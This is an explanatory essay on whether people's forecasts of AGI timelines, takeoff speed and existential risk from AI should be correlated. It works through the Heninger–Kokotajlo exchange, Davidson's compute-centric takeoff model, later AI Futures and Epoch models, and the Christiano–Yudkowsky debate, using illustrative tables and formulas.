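# Whether views on AI timelines, takeoff speed and existential risk should be correlated

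## The three forecasts and the dispute about their correlation

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence mostly concern three quantities. A person's timelines are how long they expect AI to take to reach a specified milestone, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work as well as a human professional. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from one specified level of capability to a higher one. P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of human control.

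Forecasts of AI timelines, takeoff speed and existential risk seem to be correlated. People who expect AGI soon often also expect a fast takeoff and a bad outcome, and since 2022 forecasters have disagreed about whether they should. One explanation is that the three are causally linked, so anyone who thinks the matter through will give correlated answers. The other is that people start from a general pessimism or optimism that shapes all three answers, in which case a person's three forecasts carry little more information than one.

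### What each forecast measures

For timelines, users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict the date when someone will have "devised, tested, and publicly announced" the first weakly general AI system. For takeoff speed, a Metaculus user asked how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI (casens, 2021, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*). For p(doom), Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), gave in 2023 his probability that most humans die within ten years of someone building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

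A forecast date for AGI means little unless the forecaster specifies the milestone. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and around the turn of 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 basically met that definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed because the model could not yet run a vending machine profitably, though she cared more about replacing the term. Her own milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that, together with the chips, power supply and robots they depend on, could keep copying themselves indefinitely if all humans died. In January 2026 she thought this possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Since Ball and Cotra were dating different milestones, their dates alone don't show how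 much they disagree about what AI will do next. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, likewise recommends naming a specific milestone, such as fully automated AI research or AI as adaptable as humans.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the single milestone with a series of them. An Automated Coder can take over all the coding work of a project that is building AGI. A Superhuman AI Researcher also makes the project's human researchers obsolete. A later milestone is AI that matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work. It is followed by superintelligence, which exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

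A takeoff forecast needs two such points, and forecasters choose different ones. The classic definition, from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), runs from AGI to superintelligence. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project measures from the Automated Coder. In December 2025 he gave a 30% chance that superintelligence follows within a year of it and a 60% chance that it follows within three. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, starts takeoff at the Superhuman AI Researcher in its *Simpler AI timelines model* (2026) and treats everything earlier as timelines. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, measures from AI that could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could automate all of them. He gives even odds that this takes less than three years. His best guess for the period from AGI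 to superintelligence is less than a year, unless humanity chooses to go slower. The choice of end point matters just as much as the choice of start. In late 2025, forecasters answering one question expected 32.6 months from weak AGI to superintelligent AI, while the estimate on a sister question about a superintelligent "oracle", a system that only answers questions, was 22.4 months.

Some forecasters prefer to measure takeoff by its effects on the outside world, which Davidson's compute-centric framework calls impact takeoff and separates from capabilities takeoff. Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, instead measures how many years of progress, at the old human pace,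 physical technologies such as batteries and robotics make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. She suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect very short timelines to AGI but a very slow takeoff in this sense.

Takeoff is usually measured from the point where timelines end, so changing the definition of AGI can move years from one to the other. Suppose two people in 2026 both expect a weak form of AGI in 2028, a strong form in 2031 and superintelligence in 2033. If one uses "AGI" for the weak form and the other for the strong form, the first reports timelines of two years and a takeoff of five, while the second reports timelines of five years and a takeoff of two. They agree on all three dates, yet comparing their answers would suggest that short timelines go with slow takeoff. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that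 people with the very shortest timelines disproportionately have a milder AGI in mind, which exaggerates the length of the takeoff they expect.

The word "slow" is also ambiguous. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complains in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that people use it both for a long takeoff and for a smooth one, without sudden jumps. A smooth takeoff can be over in months, and Raemon weakly expects smooth ones to take less calendar time on average. Speed and smoothness are separate properties, and "takeoff speed" should refer only to the first.

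Even one person on one day can give widely different figures for p(doom), depending on which outcome counts as doom. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces Christiano's full set of figures. He gave 22% to an AI takeover. He gave 20% to most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, of which 11 points came from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism. He gave 46% to humanity having somehow irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. Any of these could be quoted as his p(doom), though the highest is more than twice the lowest.

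### The 2022 exchange

In November 2022 Jeffrey Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, suggested that many people answer such questions from an overall mood. Heninger, who was writing for the research group AI Impacts, had come across a survey of climate experts in which those who expected severe damage, and had little confidence in current efforts to limit it, were more opposed to geoengineering than their less pessimistic colleagues. He thought this backwards, since people who expect the worst should be more willing to consider other remedies. His guess was that each expert first settles how bad climate change is overall and then answers every specific question to match. He called this overall judgement a general factor of doom and wondered whether people in AI alignment do the same. To make the suspicion testable he listed nine questions:

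1. How long will it be until someone develops AGI?
2. How hard a takeoff will follow?
3. How fragile are good values, and are two similar ethical systems similarly good?
4. How hard is it to teach an AI a value system?
5. How hard is it to make an AGI corrigible, that is, willing to accept correction?
6. Will simple alignment failures come before catastrophic ones?
7. How likely is human extinction if nobody solves the alignment problem?
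8. How hard is it to design good governance for research on AI capabilities?
9. How hard is it to put that governance in place and enforce it?

Heninger accepted that some pairs on the list may correlate for good reason, though he expected people to disagree about which. Christiano, as Heninger read him, thought short timelines and fast takeoff were anti-correlated. Someone else might divide the list into questions about how simple AGI is and questions about how hard it is to align things, and expect correlation only within each group. Because the arguments vary so much, Heninger would find a correlation across all nine surprising and take it as a sign that one general attitude was shaping people's answers. He admitted that he had no good evidence for such a correlation, only a vague impression, and a spot check of survey data did not support it. He thought the pattern resembled the halo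 effect and mood affiliation, two biases in which a general impression or mood influences particular beliefs.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked on the AI Futures Model, replied in a comment that he agreed with Heninger in spirit, but that timelines, takeoff speeds and p(doom) "really should be heavily correlated". He was surprised that people's views on them were not more correlated.

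- **Slower takeoff brings AGI sooner.** This happens through research acceleration, the speed-up of AI progress that comes from AI systems doing AI research. Scott Alexander illustrates the loop in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*: an early coding assistant does, say, 1% of the work of creating a new AI, more advanced systems might do 2%, 5% or 50%, and an AGI could by definition do all of it. In a slow takeoff the half-capable systems are around for longer before AGI, and they help to build it.
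- **AGI that is hard to build comes later and takes off more slowly.** Kokotajlo regards timelines as mainly a function of training requirements, the amount of computation it takes to train AGI with the algorithms of a fixed year. The higher the requirements, the later AGI arrives and the more gradually the field covers the distance to it.
- **Less time means more risk.** Short timelines and fast takeoff both leave the world less time to prepare and react, and leave developers less time to correct failures, mistakes and bugs.

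The argument from difficulty rests on a common cause. High training requirements both delay AI's arrival and slow the takeoff, although neither of these effects causes the other.

One reader asked whether Kokotajlo had made a slip and meant that *faster* takeoff brings AGI sooner. He had not, but the question was fair, because his first two claims link takeoff speed to AGI's arrival in opposite ways. The claim about research acceleration links a slow takeoff to an early AGI, while the claim about difficulty links it to a late one. Both can be true because they rest on different comparisons. The first compares cases where AGI is equally difficult but useful AI systems appear earlier or later along the way, and the second compares cases where the difficulty of AGI varies.

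Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) had already discussed this problem. In a 2018 essay, Christiano wrote that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects an abrupt takeoff, called this phrasing disingenuous because people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect the large impact to come later, measured from today. Christiano meant sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the date of this arrival isn't fixed, because it depends on what one believes about how cognitive ability scales.

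Later in the thread, Kokotajlo judged that research acceleration is real but too weak to outweigh the opposing reasons, so short timelines and fast takeoff go together on balance. He thought he remembered Christiano conceding this in conversation and saying that AGI by 2030 would probably mean a very fast takeoff. Cotra similarly writes in a footnote to her Planned Obsolescence essay that a slower takeoff probably comes with longer timelines to automated science.

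His reply covered less than Heninger's list. Of the three forecasts, only timelines and takeoff are among the nine questions; Heninger wanted people to work out p(doom) at the end, from their separate answers. Another commenter listed four pessimistic beliefs that seemed to have no good reason to correlate with the rest: that warning shots will change nobody's behaviour, that someone will put heavy resources into AGI despite serious efforts to prevent it, that narrow AI has no strategic importance, and that computing power will keep getting cheaper on trend. Kokotajlo basically agreed. He wrote that these four should in theory correlate only mildly with views on timelines and takeoff, and that measuring how strongly they correlate in practice would help show how much bias there is.

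### What "correlated" can mean

Kokotajlo put no number on "heavily". The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to +1. For a group of forecasters answering two questions, it is the average product of each person's two answers, with each answer measured as its distance above or below the group's average in standard deviations (the typical spread). People who are above average on both questions or below average on both raise the coefficient, and people who are above on one and below on the other lower it. At +1 all the answers lie on a rising straight line, at −1 they lie on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line tendency. The square of the coefficient is the share of the variation in one answer that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. That share is 9% for a coefficient of 0.3 and about half for 0.7.

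The sign of each correlation depends on which end of each scale counts as high. An alarmed forecaster gives a small number of years until AGI and a small number of months for takeoff, but a large p(doom), so raw data can show a negative correlation even when the alarming views go together. Counting short timelines, fast takeoff and high risk as the high end of each scale avoids this, because a positive correlation then always means that the alarming answers go together. Under this convention, the difficulty of AGI tends to produce a positive correlation between timelines and takeoff, research acceleration tends to produce a negative one, and the shortage of time tends to produce a positive correlation between each of them and p(doom).

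A correlation also has to be taken across a set of cases. One possible set is the ways the coming decades might go, in which case the question is whether takeoff tends to be faster in futures where AGI comes early. Causal mechanisms bear directly on this question. Modellers approximate the correlation by running a simulation many times with different settings, as the AI Futures Project does, and comparing the runs.

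A single person's probabilities can also be correlated, if learning that AGI will arrive by 2030 would change her estimate of takeoff speed or of existential risk. Metaculus, for example, has a question on how the existential risk from AGI depends on when it arrives, with a separate probability for each period.

Surveys measure a third thing, correlation across people, which is the tendency of those who give a higher answer to one question to give a higher, or lower, answer to another. This correlation can exist even if no individual believes the quantities are correlated. If one forecaster expects AGI in 2030 and a one-year takeoff, and another expects AGI in 2060 and a ten-year takeoff, their answers correlate even if each believes that the length of takeoff doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Conversely, a hundred forecasters who share the same model and inputs may all believe that the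 quantities are tightly linked, but a survey of them will find no correlation because they will all give the same answers.

Kokotajlo argued from causes in the world to the views that people ought to hold, which requires an assumption about what people disagree on. If forecasters differ mainly over how much computation AGI requires, those with low estimates will expect both short timelines and a fast takeoff, and the two views will be positively correlated even without pessimism. If they agree on the requirements and differ mainly over how gradually useful AI systems appear on the way to AGI, short timelines and fast takeoff could be negatively correlated. Heninger's general factor would also be a common cause, but one in the forecaster's mind, and it could make people's answers correlate even on questions about things that are unrelated in the world.

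## How the difficulty of building AGI ties short timelines to fast takeoff

Kokotajlo's argument from difficulty starts with the computation needed to train AGI, which forecasters measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Developers train each generation of AI with more computation than the last, and with better algorithms that achieve more per operation. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. AGI arrives when the largest training run uses enough effective compute.

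Forecasters measure effective compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because the numbers are so large. If AGI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training run, it is four orders of magnitude away. AI that falls short of AGI, and needs less effective compute, could already do a good part of the economy's work. The FLOP gap is the difference in effective compute between that AI and AGI.

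Low requirements bring AGI forward because developers have less distance to cover, and they also tend to shorten the takeoff, for two reasons. First, the gap between useful AI and AGI is part of the distance to AGI, so if AGI is four orders of magnitude away and useful AI hasn't arrived yet, the gap must be smaller than four. Second, developers cross the gap faster if they reach it while their spending is still growing fast. For some years they can enlarge their training runs quickly by using a larger share of the world's AI chips. Once they use most of the share they can get, their runs grow only as fast as chip production, chip quality and algorithms allow.

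The table shows some invented cases. Distances are in orders of magnitude, growth is in orders of magnitude per year, and takeoff is measured from useful AI to AGI.

| Case | Distance to AGI | FLOP gap | Growth | Useful AI after | AGI after | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy AGI | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| Hard AGI | 12 | 4 | 1 for five years, then 0.4 | 12.5 years | 22.5 years | 10 years |
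| Hard AGI, narrow gap | 12 | 1 | 1 for five years, then 0.4 | 20 years | 22.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Hard AGI, steady growth | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 years | 12 years | 4 years |

When AGI is hard, growth slows after five years with seven orders of magnitude still to go. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, those take 17.5 years, so AGI arrives after 22.5 years. The takeoff, which covers the last four orders of magnitude, takes ten years. That is ten times as long as in the easy case, because the gap is 4 times as wide and growth is 2.5 times slower. Each of the last two rows of the table removes one of these factors. All four cases leave out AI's help with AI research, which would shorten every takeoff in the table.

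Short timelines imply a fast takeoff much more firmly than long timelines imply a slow one. Someone who expects AGI in four years, and thinks useful AI is still to come, can't consistently expect a ten-year takeoff. But someone who expects AGI in 22.5 years could expect a takeoff of either ten years or two and a half.

Once useful AI has arrived, the takeoff has a fixed starting date, so each year a forecaster adds to the date of AGI also adds a year to the takeoff.

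### Davidson's compute-centric framework

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) turned this reasoning into a simulation. It built on Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Cotra that used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. Cotra then projected how fast better algorithms would lower that requirement and how fast training runs would grow. Davidson kept her range of requirements (multiplied by ten, because his AGI is a higher bar than her milestone) but made two large changes. In his model, progress in chips and algorithms depends on how much people spend on research, and AI does a growing share of the work before AGI arrives.

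Three quantities multiply together to give the size of the largest training run:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because these factors multiply, their growth rates add. The length of the takeoff is then roughly the FLOP gap divided by the average combined growth rate.

Davidson defines takeoff as the period between AI being able to "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to readily automate 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. AI can readily automate a task if doing so would be profitable, organisations could make the necessary changes within a year, and there are enough chips to run the AI in place of the people who now do the work. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could account for 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the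 world. AI that could readily automate 20% of tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

His best guess for the FLOP gap was four orders of magnitude, though he found anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence was weak and pointed in different directions:

- **Earlier language models.** OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 300 times the training computation of GPT-2. Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude.
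- **Brain size.** People with brains 10% larger have about five more IQ points on average. Davidson extrapolated this, "heroically" in his own word, to a gap of about two orders.
- **Tangled jobs.** The tasks within a job depend on each other, so AI that can take over a fifth of them without much reorganisation may be close to taking over all of them. This suggests a narrower gap.
- **Length of tasks.** Training is cheap if each example takes the AI a few seconds of thought and very expensive if each takes months. If short examples are enough for 20% of tasks but the rest need long ones, the gap exceeds five orders.

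Task length is another reason, besides the ceiling, to expect a wide gap if AGI is hard to build. If some tasks need long and expensive training, that raises the requirement for AGI but not for AI that does the easier 20% of tasks.

The ceiling depends on how far AI has already progressed. In 2023 Davidson thought that 10<sup>27</sup> effective FLOP, about 300 times the largest run at the time, would not be enough to reach the 20% mark. His median requirement for AGI was 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so the gap could be at most nine orders of magnitude. If the requirement were 10<sup>31</sup>, the gap could be at most four.

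Davidson first estimated how quickly human investment alone would close the gap. He assumed that investors would "wake up" to AI's potential once it could readily automate about 6% of tasks. Training runs would then grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, slowing to about 0.4 once developers could no longer increase their share of the world's chips. At those rates, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years to close, while a gap of two takes only two or three, because developers can cover much of it by increasing their share of chips. His simulation includes more bottlenecks, which raised the eight-year estimate to twelve. Adding AI's contribution to research and economic growth lowered it to five.

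Davidson then ran the simulation 10,000 times with varied settings, and the median takeoff fell to about three years. The ceiling is partly responsible. A low requirement combined with a wide gap would mean that AI could already automate a good deal of the economy, so he redrew any settings that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1% of it. This lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

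His median requirement of 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP was higher than some other people's, so he reran the simulation with a median of 10<sup>31</sup>. He had also given personal probabilities for both cases in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* in January 2023, after adjusting for what he thought the simulation left out. The dates in the table are now outdated, but comparing its columns still shows how much the difficulty of building AGI matters in his framework.

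| | Median requirement 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP | Median requirement 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| **Davidson's own probabilities** | | |
| Takeoff under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Takeoff under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Takeoff under 10 years | 80% | 90% |
| **Simulation** | | |
| Median date for automating all cognitive tasks | 2043 | 2034 |
| Takeoff, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
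| Takeoff, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |
| Takeoff in AI research tasks, median | 4.3 years | 3.7 years |

In Davidson's model, cutting AGI's training requirement by a factor of 100,000 brings AGI forward by almost a decade and shortens the median takeoff by about 40%. Of all the inputs he varied, the training requirement affected takeoff speed most, followed by the FLOP gap. But the spread within each column is much larger than the difference between the columns. With the higher requirement, the 90th-percentile takeoff lasts about 16 times as long as the 10th-percentile one.

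The slowest takeoffs depend most on AGI being difficult to build. Davidson found it hard to make the model produce a takeoff longer than ten years unless AGI would have taken at least 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. He thought it was difficult to believe that AI will have a huge economic impact decades before AGI without also believing that AGI has extremely high training requirements. That impact would attract investment and speed up research, and training runs would then grow fast enough to meet a moderate requirement within about ten years.

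The link is much weaker in the last row of the table, which measures takeoff by the tasks involved in software and hardware research, starting when AI could readily automate 20% of them. On this measure, the lower requirement shortens the median takeoff by only about seven months and barely changes the 10th percentile, which goes from 1.6 years to 1.7. Davidson's results therefore support the link less strongly for the automation of AI research than for the economy as a whole.

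If AGI takes very little compute to train, the step from AGI to superintelligence might even be slower. Davidson's estimate that this step will be short relies largely on developers setting huge numbers of AGIs to work on research. But if AGI took less than 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP to train, it might arrive before developers could run enough copies to speed up research much.

Davidson built some of the simulation's correlation into its inputs. He specified a medium correlation between high training requirements and a wide gap, and another between low requirements and fast-growing investment, since spending that starts lower has more room to rise. Both assumptions are reasonable, and the ceiling would produce some correlation without them. But he thought he had probably overestimated the correlations between his inputs, which made the extreme outcomes more extreme. His takeoff figures also exclude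 runs in which AI could not automate all cognitive tasks by 2100, and these made up at least a tenth of the runs with the higher requirement.

### The link in later models

Epoch AI, the research group that programmed Davidson's simulation, took over the FLOP gap for its own model of how AI automation affects the economy, *GATE* (2025). In that model the share of automated tasks stays at its initial level until effective compute reaches the near edge of the gap. From there it rises in a straight line with each order of magnitude until AI can do everything. If *f* is the initial share and *G* is the gap in orders of magnitude, then

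extra share of tasks automated per order of magnitude = (1 − *f*) / *G*

When *f* is close to zero, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another half of all tasks if the gap is two orders of magnitude, and another fifth if the gap is five.

Epoch sets the gap as a fraction of the remaining distance to AGI, with a default of 0.52. If AGI is ten orders of magnitude away, the gap is 5.2 orders of magnitude, and if AGI is five away, the gap is 2.6. If effective compute grew at a constant rate, takeoff would always last 52% of the time left until AGI, and timelines and takeoff would be perfectly correlated. Epoch chose to model the gap this way, so the pattern in *GATE* isn't independent evidence that the gap is narrower if AGI is easier to build.

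The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) bases its requirement for AGI on coding tasks rather than on the human brain. Its developers extrapolate METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, counted in the time it takes a skilled human, and judge how long the tasks must be before AI can replace a project's coders. They still found that model runs with shorter timelines tend to have faster takeoffs.

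Their evidence concerns what happens after AI has taken over AI research. In the fastest takeoffs, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research takes less time than the one before, even if only AI's "research taste" improves, meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. With Lifland's settings, each doubling took less than about 0.7 times as long as the last in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of the runs in which AI became a superhuman coder as early as 2027.

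The developers gave two reasons for the correlation. First, some settings strengthen the effect of automation both before and after AI takes over coding, so they make that happen sooner and speed up what follows. Second, the developers had specified that AI which improves quickly at coding tends to improve quickly at research taste. Neither reason involves a FLOP gap, but both are common causes of short timelines and fast takeoff. The general point also applies to Davidson's framework, since anything that speeds up AI progress throughout will shorten both the time to useful AI and the time from there to AGI.

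The AI Futures Project notes that computation and algorithms both advanced more quickly than Davidson expected. Newer data moves his model's median date for AGI to the late 2020s or early 2030s. *GATE* gives 2034 with its median settings.

### Kokotajlo's tension between short timelines and slow takeoff

Before he replied to Heninger, Kokotajlo had argued that timelines under ten years are in tension with a slow takeoff as Christiano defines it, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If human-level AGI arrives in 2030, Kokotajlo reasoned, Christiano's view implies that the world economy should double in 2029, after doubling over 2025 to 2028, and that growth should probably have been accelerating already when he wrote. He saw no sign of this. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the roughly 3% that Davidson assumed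 for an economy without AI automation. Growth was not close to 19% in 2025 and has not been so far in 2026.

Kokotajlo also gave a reason based on investment. If existing ideas and less than seven orders of magnitude of extra computation would produce something extremely powerful, investors are missing an enormous opportunity. When they notice, they can enlarge training runs very quickly, because the industry won't have matured enough in under ten years to use up its room for growth. This is the same mechanism as the rising share of chips in Davidson's model.

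Someone can resolve the tension between short timelines and slow takeoff by giving up either belief. Kokotajlo thought that Cotra and Christiano mostly kept slow takeoff and lowered their probability of AGI within ten years. He mostly did the opposite because he found the arguments about timelines more solid than those about takeoff, though he added that everyone does a bit of both. Davidson describes a similar choice in his strongest case for a slow takeoff, where someone confident that the gap is wide infers that AGI has high training requirements, instead of using the requirements to limit how wide the gap can be.

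Christiano largely accepted the link, as Kokotajlo later recalled. If AGI came within ten years, his median estimate for the length of the takeoff was perhaps a year, and he thought it would very likely last more than two months, which was still more gradual than Yudkowsky expected. But he disputed Kokotajlo's confidence in short timelines, because he didn't think the arguments were solid enough to justify a probability of 20% or more for AGI within ten years. He added that he already gave fast takeoff a probability of about 30%. Kokotajlo, who gave it about 70%, replied that they disagreed much less than he had thought.

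Whichever belief people give up, their views on timelines and takeoff speed end up correlated. People who trust the case for short timelines move towards fast takeoff, and people who trust the case for slow takeoff move towards later AGI. Both groups reason from the same link between the two, so the correlation doesn't depend on either group being optimistic or pessimistic.

The weak point is the use of world output. Christiano's definition doesn't require the four-year doubling to come before AGI. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expected the takeoff in capabilities to last about three years, but he expected deployment across the economy, from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, to take about ten if people manage to align AI. With delays like that, AGI could arrive in 2030 and world output could still double over four years in the early 2030s before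 it first doubles in one. Short timelines would then be compatible with a slow takeoff as Christiano defines it, though not with a slow takeoff in capabilities. Kokotajlo himself considered world output a poor measure, because he expected the decisive events to happen before it accelerates.

### If AGI needs a new idea

The argument from difficulty assumes that developers approach AGI along one continuous path. In Davidson's framework, some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, and every later improvement in algorithms lowers that amount. AI also improves smoothly as the inputs grow. Under these assumptions, the distance to AGI and the width of the gap are measured along the same path, so one limits the other.

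AGI might instead depend on an idea that nobody has had yet. Suppose one forecaster expects that idea in five years and another in 25, and both think developers could scale it up to AGI within months. They disagree about timelines by 20 years but expect the same takeoff. The idea's arrival date depends on the course of research, so it is weak evidence about how quickly developers can exploit the idea.

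In a group that disagrees about how AGI will be built, the people with longer timelines could even be the ones who expect a faster takeoff. Some might expect developers to reach AGI by scaling current methods, within ten years and after a takeoff of several years. Others might expect a new kind of algorithm that arrives later and then improves very fast, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes does. The argument from difficulty is therefore strongest among people who agree that scaling leads to AGI and disagree only about how much scaling is needed.

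Davidson put the probability of a substantial sudden jump around the human level at about 6%, where "substantial" means more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Mostly because he allowed for such jumps, his own probability of a takeoff in under one year was about ten percentage points higher than the simulation's.

Kokotajlo has also become less sure of the link. In a December 2025 comment on the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he wrote that he wasn't sure the model's correlation between short timelines and fast takeoff was correct. Part of him thought that takeoff should be extremely fast if AGI arrives late, because so much computing power would be available by then.

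## How AI's help with research makes a slow takeoff bring AGI sooner

Disagreement about how hard AGI is to build tends to link short timelines with fast takeoff, but disagreement about how soon AI can help with AI research can link them with slow takeoff. For AGI of a given difficulty, the earlier AI can help with this research, the longer the takeoff lasts and the sooner AGI arrives.

Christiano made this case in his 2018 essay, which he and Yudkowsky discuss passage by passage. He thought the main disagreement was about what happens before superintelligent AI exists, not after. In a fast takeoff, weaker AI systems may have significant effects, but these are tiny compared with those of the first real AGI. Economic growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between. In a slow takeoff, developers build a slightly worse AI before they build an incredibly intelligent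 one, and it already makes the economy grow almost as fast, so AI's large effects come sooner.

A slightly worse AI would also speed up AI research. This turns an argument about earlier effects into an argument about earlier AGI.

### The effect at a fixed level of difficulty

Suppose AGI is six orders of magnitude of effective compute away and developers cover one order of magnitude a year. If AI gives no help before AGI, they need six years. Now suppose AI doubles the pace of progress from the halfway point. The first three orders of magnitude still take three years, but the last three take only 1.5, so AGI arrives after 4.5 years. The takeoff, measured from the point where AI starts to help, lasts 1.5 years.

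The table varies only the point at which AI starts to help. Its help always doubles the pace.

| AI starts to help | AI starts to help after | AGI after | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at AGI | 6 years | 6 years | none |
| 1 order of magnitude before AGI | 5 years | 5.5 years | 0.5 years |
| 3 orders of magnitude before AGI | 3 years | 4.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 5 orders of magnitude before AGI | 1 year | 3.5 years | 2.5 years |

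If *g* is the number of orders of magnitude over which AI helps, and *s* is the factor by which it speeds up progress, then

years until AGI = 6 − *g* × (1 − 1/*s*)

length of takeoff in years = *g* / *s*

When *s* is 2, each extra order of magnitude of help brings AGI half a year closer and makes the takeoff half a year longer. Among forecasters who disagreed only about *g*, short timelines and fast takeoff would be perfectly negatively correlated.

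### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky objected to the word "sooner" because people disagree about when superintelligence comes within reach. He suggested drawing AI's impact over time as two curves, one for a slow takeoff and one for a fast takeoff. The slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, but climbs gradually and peaks later. Someone with Christiano's view might expect the first noticeable effects slightly earlier than Yudkowsky does, but the enormous effects years later.

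This objection is compatible with the worked example, which fixes the distance to AGI at six orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky was comparing people who disagree about how cognitive ability scales, and therefore about that distance. If one person thinks AGI is six orders of magnitude away and AI won't help with research before then, while another thinks it is twelve away and AI will help over the last six, the second person expects both a slower takeoff and a later AGI, after nine years instead of six at the example's pace.

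He also doubted that weaker AI systems would have much effect. A system that contains 19 of the 20 insights needed for a powerful AI might not have 95% of the powerful AI's ability, and a system with 95% of the ability might not have even 10% of the impact. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, added little to existing technology but broke the trend in how well computers played. Yudkowsky could not think of a forerunner of Amazon that shared nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is worth a tenth as much today. Regulation also adds thresholds. For example, AI that could drive a car has little effect until officials allow it on the road.

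Yudkowsky also gave the example of chimpanzees, whose brains have most of what human brains have but whose impact on the world is far less than a tenth of ours. Christiano had argued in his essay that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers make each system as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that evolution still got from an ape brain to a human one with a fairly small change in design. This suggests to him that a small change to an AI's design could also add a great deal of general ability at once.

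If Yudkowsky is right, *s* stays close to 1 until shortly before AGI. He sketched a possible history in which an AI company uses an early system in a dozen experiments, where it tentatively helps build smaller AIs. The company then has the next generation improve itself, gives it ten times the computing time, and soon has a superintelligence. With such a history, AGI in the worked example would arrive in only slightly less than six years.

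AI's help could matter and still, as Kokotajlo judged, be too weak to reverse the overall link between short timelines and fast takeoff. If AI speeds up progress by 10%, each additional order of magnitude over which it helps brings AGI forward by about a month. If AI doubles the pace, each brings AGI forward by six months. But an additional order of magnitude of difficulty before AI starts to help delays AGI by a year, and forecasters can easily differ by several orders of magnitude about difficulty. Davidson alone tested two median requirements that were five orders of magnitude apart.

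### The FLOP gap in Davidson's model

The same effect appears in Davidson's compute-centric framework, where a wider FLOP gap brings AGI sooner if the training requirement stays the same. Suppose AGI requires 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If the gap is four orders of magnitude, AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks once effective compute reaches 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP, but if the gap is six, 10<sup>30</sup> is enough. Developers reach that lower threshold earlier, so investors notice and AI begins to do a substantial share of the research sooner.

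A low training requirement and a narrow gap both shorten the takeoff, but the low requirement makes AGI arrive sooner and the narrow gap makes it arrive later. This difference is easy to miss because both settings seem to belong to one aggressive forecast. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report found the effect of a narrower gap counter-intuitive and advised him to point it out whenever he compared more aggressive with less aggressive settings.

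The reviewer also thought that Davidson had probably underestimated the gap. Several of Davidson's lines of evidence gave only a minimum for its width, and the reviewer argued that the largest of these minimums would be a better guide than their average. Someone who accepts this criticism but keeps the same training requirement would expect a slower takeoff and an earlier AGI than Davidson did.

Useful AI can also bring AGI sooner by earning revenue that companies can spend on computing power for their next models. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year when he wrote in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate would rise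 with Anthropic's share of the total even if no company grew faster than before.

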